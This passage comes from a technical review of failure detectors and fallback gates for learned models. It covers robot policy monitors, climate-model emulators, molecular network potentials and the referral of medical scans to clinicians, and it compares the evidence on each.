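*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing the detector with a clock that uses no sensors and raises an alarm after a set number of steps. The clock's balanced accuracy matched or exceeded FIPER's on four of FIPER's five test tasks. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. In a test with another policy, changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

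FIPER did better on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms. The clock never scored significantly higher on it and was clearly worse on two tasks. Li, Fan and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to runs still going after a quarter of the maximum time, where a clock is no better than chance. FIPER was better than chance on two tasks, with balanced accuracies of 0.547 and 0.601, but not at any point on the block-pushing task. On those two tasks, image novelty alone did at least as well as the two-condition alarm. So FIPER's signals carry some information beyond elapsed time, but less than its scores over whole runs suggest.

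The same caution applies to trained detectors. Gu and colleagues cut every run of a task to the length of the shortest, which removes the clock's advantage within that task. But the length of the shortest run still varies between tasks. When Li, Fan and colleagues pooled the tasks, a clock had an AUROC of 0.587.

### Two policies against one coverage score

Some methods train a second policy. One is velocity-field disagreement, from separate work by Römer and colleagues, which applies to policies that turn random noise into movements over several small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which is how the planned movements should change next. The score measures how much the velocities of separately trained policies differ. In the original tests, it followed the success rate more closely than six other scores did, and using it to choose new demonstrations reduced the number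 needed by at least 22%.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, asked whether the second policy is necessary. Their alternative is a coverage score calculated from one policy's internal features. It compares the features z of a new situation with those of the training demonstrations, using the similarity

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

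where ℓ sets the distance at which similarity fades. With a single demonstration z₁, the score is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, z₁)² / (1 + λ)

where λ is a small constant. The score is almost zero at the demonstration itself, about 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and nearly 1 at a distance of 3ℓ. With many demonstrations, a matrix formula replaces the fraction, so that near-duplicates don't count as separate evidence.

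Keller and colleagues calculated two versions of this score for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action policy. One uses features taken after the network has combined the images, instruction and robot position, and the other uses features close to the action output.

They then ranked starting situations by uncertainty and referred the most uncertain ones to a stronger policy, trained on demonstrations of all the tasks. The stronger policy succeeded in 78–81% of runs. The original policy succeeded in 24% at first, and in 47–53% after training on more demonstrations. The table shows how much referring situations by uncertainty improved on referring them at random, averaged over all possible shares of referrals. A value of 1 is the gain from the best ranking in hindsight, and 0 is no better than random. The last column comes from a further experiment with altered images and instructions.

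| Ranking | All tasks together | Within each task | Within each task, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage score near the action output | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Coverage score of the combined inputs | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Velocity-field disagreement, two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | 0 | not tested |
| Gain observed in one earlier run | not tested | 0.27 | 0.21 |

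When all tasks were pooled, the differences between the coverage scores and the two-policy ensemble were within the margin of error. Counting the demonstrations of each task worked as well as any of these methods. At the first checkpoint, the original policy almost always failed on the seven tasks it had never trained on and usually succeeded on the other three, so separating the familiar tasks from the new ones was enough to produce a good ranking.

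Ranking situations within a task was much harder, partly because the same starting position often led to success in one run and failure in the next. This execution noise accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes at the later checkpoint, while lasting differences between starting positions of the same task accounted for only 20–25%. Even a ranking based on the gain observed in an actual run scored only 0.27 when Keller and colleagues tested it on other runs. The low figures for all three uncertainty scores therefore provide little evidence about which one ranks situations best.

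The altered inputs created larger and more consistent differences. With the wrist camera's image blacked out, the original policy never succeeded, while the stronger one, which had trained on such alterations, succeeded in 50% of runs. The coverage score near the action output beat the ensemble by 0.06 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.10). But unfamiliar inputs did not always justify a referral. Mild image noise was detectable but harmless, and when an object partly hid the target, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the original.

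The coverage scores also use less GPU time. Scoring 500 situations took 38.8 minutes with the ensemble and 0.8 minutes with the coverage score of the combined inputs, about 50 times less. The version near the action output, which was better at choosing referrals within a task, took 8.9 minutes, about four times less than the ensemble. The ensemble also needed about four GPU-hours to pretrain its second policy.

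Two policies are the smallest possible ensemble. By the chi-square formula, a variance estimated from two predictions of one quantity has a relative standard deviation of 141%, compared with 71% for five predictions. Velocity-field disagreement combines many outputs, which may reduce this noise, but a larger ensemble could still do better. The stronger policy started each task from the beginning, so these referral gains don't measure how well it could take over partway through.

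The evidence for trained gates over ensembles in robot handovers is mostly indirect, because few studies directly compare an independently trained ensemble with a gate trained on failures. Of the two, Keller and colleagues tested only the ensemble, and Gu and colleagues only the gate. Wang tested both in a simulated arena, and the trained classifier prevented more collisions, but Wang used the signals only to penalise routes, not to hand over control.

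### What happens after the alarm

An accurate alarm is useful only if the fallback can still improve the outcome. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this by saving the complete state of a simulated robot at regular intervals and restarting from each saved state many times, for 128,340 restarts in total. After a restart, either the policy continued, or the robot paused, opened its gripper if it had been closing it, and pulled back before the policy resumed.

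For one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, they examined 66 failed runs with a limit of 220 steps. They counted a failure as recoverable if the run had a saved state from which the response had at least a 50% chance of success. By this criterion, 14 failures were recoverable by continuing, 33 by scripted recovery, and 34 with a choice between the two. A perfect alarm could not have helped with the other 32 using either response. Scripted recovery was sometimes worse than continuing. On a deliberately weakened version of the policy, 43 of 51 failures were recoverable by scripted recovery, compared with 50 by continuing.

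The opportunity to recover also ended early. Among failures that were recoverable at some point, the last state suitable for continuing came at a median of step 44, and the last state suitable for scripted recovery at step 64. The alarm from one monitor, which detected when the arm had stopped moving, came at step 133 on average. When the response was to continue, every monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the recoverable failures that it detected. Poor monitors only partly explain this, because alarms at random times were also too late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

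The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when this saves time overall. Let p be the share of runs that fail, G the time saved by stopping a failed run early and B the time lost by stopping a successful one. For a detector that catches every failure, resetting is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate f satisfies

f < pG / ((1 − p)B)

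They assumed that one reset is equivalent to ten typical successful runs. For OpenVLA-OFT, p was 13.7%. Stopping a failure at the very first step would save 0.23 resets, and a false alarm would add the equivalent of about 1.24. The limit on the false-alarm rate f is then about 3%, even for a detector that identifies every failure immediately. For the monitor of arm movement, which missed some failures and detected the rest late, the limit was 1%, but its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%.

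On the two strong policies, none of the monitors tested had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening. A detector modelled on the one by Gu and colleagues ranked failures well, but its threshold did not carry over to new tasks. It raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs, when the target was 5%. A monitor based on the variance of sampled actions had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and came closest to matching the cost of never intervening. It ran on a different policy from the detector, however, so the two results do not show which signal is better.

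These results depend on how serious a failure is. Every failure in the study was a run that timed out, and nothing broke. If a failure could damage the robot or injure someone, stopping a failing run would save far more than 0.23 resets, and a higher false-alarm rate would be acceptable. Failures were also rare. On the weakened policy, the trained detector did produce a net saving in three of six tests, with the largest saving where 34% of runs failed.

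Better timing may not be enough if the response is weak. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, cite Soddy and colleagues, who predicted a policy's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably raised its success rate. Shen, Chen and colleagues had more success with their own system, RoboHarness-Zero, in which a general vision-language model watches the robot. If the robot stops making progress, the model first rewords the instruction. It usually takes control of the arm only after two failed physical attempts, and then returns control to the policy.

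In 200 simulated household scenes, this supervision raised one policy's success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. It rescued 37 of the 85 runs that the policy failed alone and lost 11 of the 115 that it would have completed. If the policy alone succeeds at rate b and supervision rescues a share s of its failures, then the share r of successes that survive supervision must be at least

r ≥ 1 − s(1 − b)/b

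With b = 0.575 and s = 0.435, r must be at least 68%, and it was 90.4%. For a policy that already succeeds 95% of the time, the same rescue rate would require r to be about 98%. A better policy thus leaves less room for harmful interventions, which fits the finding that no monitor clearly helped the two strong policies.

The system made an average of 71 requests per run to the supervising vision-language model, and waiting for the answers took 87% of the total time. Recovery was still weak. In a separate check with a smaller supervising model, 22 of 35 failed attempts at a step remained unfinished after the intervention. Sometimes the policy could not find or select the object after regaining control because of the arm position the supervising model had chosen.

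## Weather models, molecular simulation and medical referral

In the robot studies, the fallback often could not prevent failure even when the alarm was correct. Weather models and molecular simulation have a more dependable fallback, usually a physical calculation that scientists trust but would like to run less often. In medicine the fallback is a clinician, whose error rate hospitals can measure.

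### A second network that predicts the first one's error

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns of air and calculates, step by step, how sunlight, clouds and other processes change each one. In *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes*, Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues (2008) used a model in which these processes took about 70% of the computing time. They trained a neural network to imitate the routine for sunlight. The network converts more than 200 numbers describing a column into about 50 outputs, mainly heating rates at different heights, and runs about 20 times faster than the routine.

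The network was accurate on nearly all columns but occasionally made a very large error. In a simulation of several decades, such errors can feed into later steps. The remedy was a *compound parameterisation* ("parameterisation" is the field's word for a simplified routine that represents a physical process). For each column and time step, it works as follows:

1. A second network estimates the first network's error from the same inputs.
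2. If the estimate is at most 0.5 K per day, the model uses the first network.
3. Otherwise the model runs the original routine and saves its inputs and outputs for retraining.

This setting is close to ideal for an error predictor. The first network is meant to reproduce the routine, so the fallback's error is zero by definition and the gate only has to estimate the network's error. Labelled errors are also plentiful, because running the routine on any column produces another one. On more than 100,000 test columns, the predicted and actual errors had a correlation of 0.87.

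The gate rejected fewer than 1% of the network's outputs on the test data. This lowered the root-mean-square error only from 0.19 to 0.17 K per day, but it cut the largest negative error from 46.1 to 9.2 K per day. In 50-year simulations, the model usually used the original routine at 0.05–0.1% of grid points, and never at more than about 0.6%. In one run without the gate, errors rose from about 0.07 to 0.14 K per day around the 25th year, and adding the gate removed this rise. The climate model usually recovered from the network's errors by itself, so the gate only occasionally affected the simulation.

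The speed-up depends heavily on how rarely the gate switches. If a share r of columns goes to the routine, and the second network's own cost is negligible, then

speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/20)

This is 19.6 when r is 0.1%, but 10.3 when r is 5%. A false-alarm rate of 5%, the target for several robot monitors, would therefore remove about half the benefit of the network. Krasnopolsky and colleagues decided against simple statistical checks on the outputs partly because these raise too many false alarms.

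Krasnopolsky and colleagues argue that correcting the first network would not remove the need for a second one to predict its errors. They say the large errors come from rare combinations of hundreds of inputs, which no training set covers fully, and that investigating them all is impractical. They add that the original routine is itself an approximation with some abrupt jumps, so a few of the first network's "errors" may be improvements.

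They also tested a gate on an ocean wave model, where the network replaced a calculation of how waves exchange energy. The exact calculation takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as the rest of the model. A second network tried to reconstruct the first network's input from its output, and a poor reconstruction triggered the exact calculation. Without the gate, errors built up within hours and the simulated waves failed to grow. With the gate, the waves grew realistically over 24 hours, and a stricter threshold brought them closer to the exact result. This preliminary test used a single, simple wind pattern.

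### When another part of the model changes

An emulator trained for one version of a weather model may receive different inputs in the next. *Using Machine Learning for Model Physics* (2020) lists changes in resolution, updates to other routines and a warming climate as possible causes. The cases saved in step 3 come from the conditions that the training data lacked, so briefly retraining the network on them can keep it usable until engineers have collected enough data for a full retraining.

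*Effects of Cloud Microphysics on the Universal Performance* measures the problem for a radiation network trained with one scheme for simulating cloud droplets and ice. In an idealised storm, switching to 14 other schemes raised the network's errors in heating rates and radiation by 8.6% to 41.3%. A compound parameterisation reduced these errors by 26.5% to 50.4%. Changing the cloud scheme is an input shift. It alters the inputs to the radiation calculation but not the physics of radiation, so the original routine stays correct.

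The gate can be a simple rule instead of a network. *Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator* (2021) used a Korean weather model to compare an error-predicting network with a rule based on the fraction of the sky covered by cloud. The cloud rule had the lowest error in active use, but the error network was more effective in passive use. Returning to the original routine added considerable computing time, which was offset by calculating radiation less often. This kept the radiation process 60 times faster overall.

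### Corrections that drive a climate model off course

A network can also correct a climate model's physics instead of replacing part of it. The fallback is then to leave out the correction. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, trained such a network to bring a coarse model closer to a much finer one. Their gate uses a coverage score, which is the weighted similarity between each column and thousands of stored training columns, and drops the correction if the score is too low.

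In the first results, a simulation with corrections to winds as well as temperature and humidity crashed after 38 days without the gate. With the gate, it ran for a year and was more accurate than the uncorrected model, although the gate switched off the correction in about half of all columns.

The researchers later discovered that the model had been applying the wind corrections upside down, so that the correction for the lowest layer went to the highest. Once they fixed this, the simulation no longer crashed, which showed that the gate had partly been compensating for a bug. They then repeated the test with four correcting networks that differed only in their random seed. The table gives the errors of year-long simulations relative to the finer model, averaged over these networks.

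| Simulation | Columns without correction | Temperature at about 12 km (K) | Rainfall (mm/day) | Water vapour in the column (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 100% | 2.48 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Correction everywhere | 0% | 3.30 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| Gate that compares temperatures | 5% | 2.84 | 1.37 | 3.36 |
| Gate that compares temperature and humidity | 21% | 1.24 | 1.29 | 2.38 |

The gate still helped, mainly with the networks that produced the worst climates. A poor correction can push the simulated atmosphere away from the training data, which makes the next correction likely to be worse. Dropping the correction in unfamiliar columns interrupts this loop.

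The choice of inputs to the gate mattered more than having a gate at all. With the worst of the four networks, the upper atmosphere warmed by 5–10 K, but the temperature gate seldom triggered, presumably because the training data contained similar temperatures from natural weather. Adding humidity allowed the gate to detect the drift. No single threshold suited every output. Temperatures were generally most accurate when the gate rejected about 20% of columns, and water vapour when it rejected about 60%.

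### Mixing two imperfect schemes

For the sunlight network, the fallback's output was correct by definition. In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which neither the network's output nor the fallback's is correct by definition. They trained a network on detailed storm simulations from one climate model and used it in another, ICON, alongside ICON's conventional scheme for convection (the rising and sinking air that produces thunderstorms).

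Their network has extra outputs that predict its own error. The gate converts the average predicted error into a percentile q of the values seen on validation data and gives the network a weight of

λ = (60 − q)/50, limited to the range from 0 to 1

When ensemble variance is at or below its 10th percentile, the simulation uses only the network. At the 35th percentile, the network and the conventional scheme contribute equally, and from the 60th upwards the simulation uses only the conventional scheme. In a one-year simulation, the error in average rainfall by latitude was 0.387 mm/day for this mixture, compared with 0.491 for the conventional scheme and 0.600 for a network alone.

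The mixture's advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Heuer and colleagues tried many percentile limits and chose the pair with the lowest error against the same rainfall observations. The gate was also not the only difference, because the network used alone was trained without the penalty that encouraged the mixture's network to conserve energy, water and momentum. Long-term stability did not depend on the gate either, since both the mixture and a network alone ran stably for 20 years when random noise was added to the inputs during training.

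A weakness of the gate is that its percentile limit, set on data from the original climate model, clearly did not mark the same percentile in ICON. If predicted errors in ICON had been distributed as they were on the validation data, λ would have averaged 35%, but it averaged 67%. The network therefore predicted smaller errors in ICON, which it had never seen, than on data from the original model. Heuer and colleagues interpret the difference as a considerable shift in the inputs. ICON's columns may really have been easier to predict, or the error estimates may have been too low, and we cannot tell which from the average weight.

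The predicted errors did follow a plausible pattern. The network's weight was lower in moist, unstable air, in the tropics and over high mountains, although the network received no information about terrain. The sunlight network saved time, but adding this one made the whole simulation about half as fast, with both schemes running in parallel.

### Network potentials and first-principles calculations

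Molecular simulations move atoms in very small time steps according to the forces between them. First-principles calculations derive these forces from quantum mechanics but are too slow for long simulations of many atoms. A *network potential* is a neural network trained on such calculations to predict energies and forces much faster. It is difficult to choose which arrangements of atoms, called configurations, to run the slow calculations on.

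Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DP-GEN*, automate this choice with ensemble disagreement. The usual ensemble has four networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. One of them runs a simulation, and all four predict the force on every atom in the configurations it visits. The score for a configuration is the largest disagreement over any atom i:

ε = maxᵢ √( (1/M) Σₘ ‖Fₘᵢ − F̄ᵢ‖² )

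Here Fₘᵢ is member m's predicted force on atom i and F̄ᵢ is the members' average. Two thresholds sort the configurations:

- Below the lower threshold, the networks already agree and no calculation is necessary.
- Between the thresholds, the configuration is a candidate for a first-principles calculation, whose result joins the training data.
- Above the upper threshold, the program discards the configuration, because an inaccurate potential has probably pushed the atoms into a physically unrealistic arrangement.

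The networks then retrain and the cycle repeats until simulations produce few new candidates. Suppose the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.20 eV/Å (electronvolts per ångström, a unit of force), and the four networks predict forces of 1.00, 1.02, 0.98 and 1.20 eV/Å on one atom, all in the same direction. Their disagreement is 0.088 eV/Å. If no other atom has a larger disagreement, the configuration becomes a candidate.

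Most gates have no upper threshold, since the strongest disagreement is normally the best reason to use the fallback. DP-GEN can use one because it switches while building a training set, when not every configuration needs an answer. A false alarm wastes one calculation, while a miss leaves a gap in the training data that may cause wrong forces in later simulations.

Taking the maximum over atoms makes the score sensitive to a single unusual atom, which helps detect a local defect in a crystal. It also makes the score depend on system size. If each atom has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the lower threshold, a 10-atom configuration exceeds it 10% of the time and a 100-atom configuration exceeds it 63% of the time.

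### Does the disagreement follow the error?

*Deep Potentials for Materials Science* (2022), a review of this family of methods, calls disagreement among the networks a good indicator of error. It illustrates the principle with a diagram in which the standard deviation of four networks' predictions follows their error exactly, but the diagram is not evidence about real materials.

Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, trained ensembles for four case studies and tested them on structures outside the training distribution. The disagreement within an ensemble often underestimated the true error and needed calibration for each material and network design. DP-GEN's thresholds are in units of force, so if the disagreement is only half the true error, a lower threshold of 0.05 eV/Å accepts errors of up to 0.10 eV/Å. Correcting the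 threshold solves this if the disagreement ranks configurations correctly by error.

*LoUQAL* (Vinod and Zaspel, 2025) tested whether disagreement is a good way to choose training data. Its models were Gaussian processes, not neural networks, and predicted energies instead of forces, so the results apply only indirectly to DP-GEN. Each test began with 100 random molecules or configurations and added 2,000 more, one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest uncertainty.

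Choosing training data by the disagreement of five models gave worse results than choosing it at random. This was true for predicting the energies that hold 7,211 molecules together, the energy of a small molecule in many shapes, and the energies needed to excite nine larger molecules. Vinod and Zaspel cite an earlier study in which common uncertainty measures, including ensembles, concentrated on extreme configurations at the edges of the available data. Such configurations may be unfamiliar to the model but not representative of what it has to predict.

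Their alternative uses a less accurate quantum calculation that is fast enough to run on every candidate. They train a model on some of the fast results, measure its error on each remaining candidate, and choose the candidate with the largest error for the slower, more accurate calculation. For the 7,211 molecules, this reached an average error of 5 kcal/mol with about 700 training examples, compared with about 2,000 for random choice. It did almost as well as an idealised method that had access to the accurate results in advance. The fast calculation gives errors close enough to the real ones to guide the choice, so the method does not need disagreement as a substitute for error. The advantage over random choice was small for the small molecule, which was easy to learn anyway.

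### Referring scans to a clinician

In medical imaging, an ensemble-based gate refers a scan to a clinician when the members' predicted probabilities of disease differ too much. This helps only if clinicians do better on those scans than the networks would, and blurred scans may be hard for both.

If every network in the ensemble misses a tumour, the networks agree and the gate doesn't refer the scan. There is also little evidence that disagreement finds errors better than simpler signals. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* found that none of the more advanced confidence scores it tested consistently outperformed the classifier's highest probability.

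CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses past cases to learn the ranges of a diagnostic network's confidence score in which clinicians do better than the network. For each case it needs the score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis, but not the images or access to the network's weights. For example, if the network was right on 70% of past scans with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and clinicians were right on 85%, CoDoC sends new scans in that range to a clinician. This trained gate takes account of the clinicians' accuracy, but its only input for a new scan is the confidence score, so it cannot distinguish between two scans with the same score.

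Dvijotham and colleagues evaluated CoDoC on historical data. For breast cancer screening in the UK, they compared it with the standard procedure, in which two clinicians read each scan and a further review settles disagreements. At the same rate of missed cancers, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial diagnostic systems, without more missed cases.

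These comparisons did not include an ensemble gate, so they don't establish how much of the benefit comes from training on clinicians' answers. They also assume that clinicians would judge the deferred scans as they did when they read every scan, but a clinician who knows that a scan was difficult for the system may read it differently.

MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, tested a related way of dividing the work, in which an AI risk score determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Radiologists could also see the AI's assessment. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this approach required 44% fewer readings than having two radiologists read every mammogram. It also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

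The trial also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment, because a screening method that finds more cancers may not miss fewer dangerous ones. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

### Cost, delay and labelled errors

The three fields differ most in how soon anyone learns that a prediction was wrong.

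| | Sunlight in a climate model | Building a network potential | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fallback | About 20 runs of the network | One first-principles calculation | A radiologist's reading time |
| When the answer is needed | Within the same time step | Before the next round of training | Before the patient receives a result |
| Source of labelled errors | The original routine, on any column | Each first-principles calculation | Biopsies, and years of follow-up for clear results |
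| Possible harm from a miss | Heating errors that build up | Wrong forces in later simulations | A cancer treated later |

The case for a trained gate is stronger when labels are easy to obtain. In the climate model, engineers can produce as many examples of error as they like, so they have little reason to infer error from ensemble disagreement. In molecular simulation every label takes a lot of computation, so a signal that needs no labels is more attractive, although the results of Vinod and Zaspel suggest trying a fast approximate calculation first. Medicine has large archives of past cases, but the label for a clear scan can take years to arrive, and by then the hospital may have replaced the network.

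Most of the evidence from weather and molecular simulation concerns efficiency and accuracy. When a simulation crashes or drifts, researchers lose computing time and can run it again. The reduction in extreme heating errors is closer to evidence about safety because it concerns rare failures that an average can obscure, but no patient or robot depended on the result. CoDoC's reduced workload is also a gain in efficiency. Its unchanged rate of missed cancers is relevant to safety, although that result comes only from historical data.

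MASAI's count of interval cancers is the most direct evidence on harmful misses. The trial supports using an AI score to decide how much human attention a scan receives. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether a gate can safely let a network classify scans without a radiologist.
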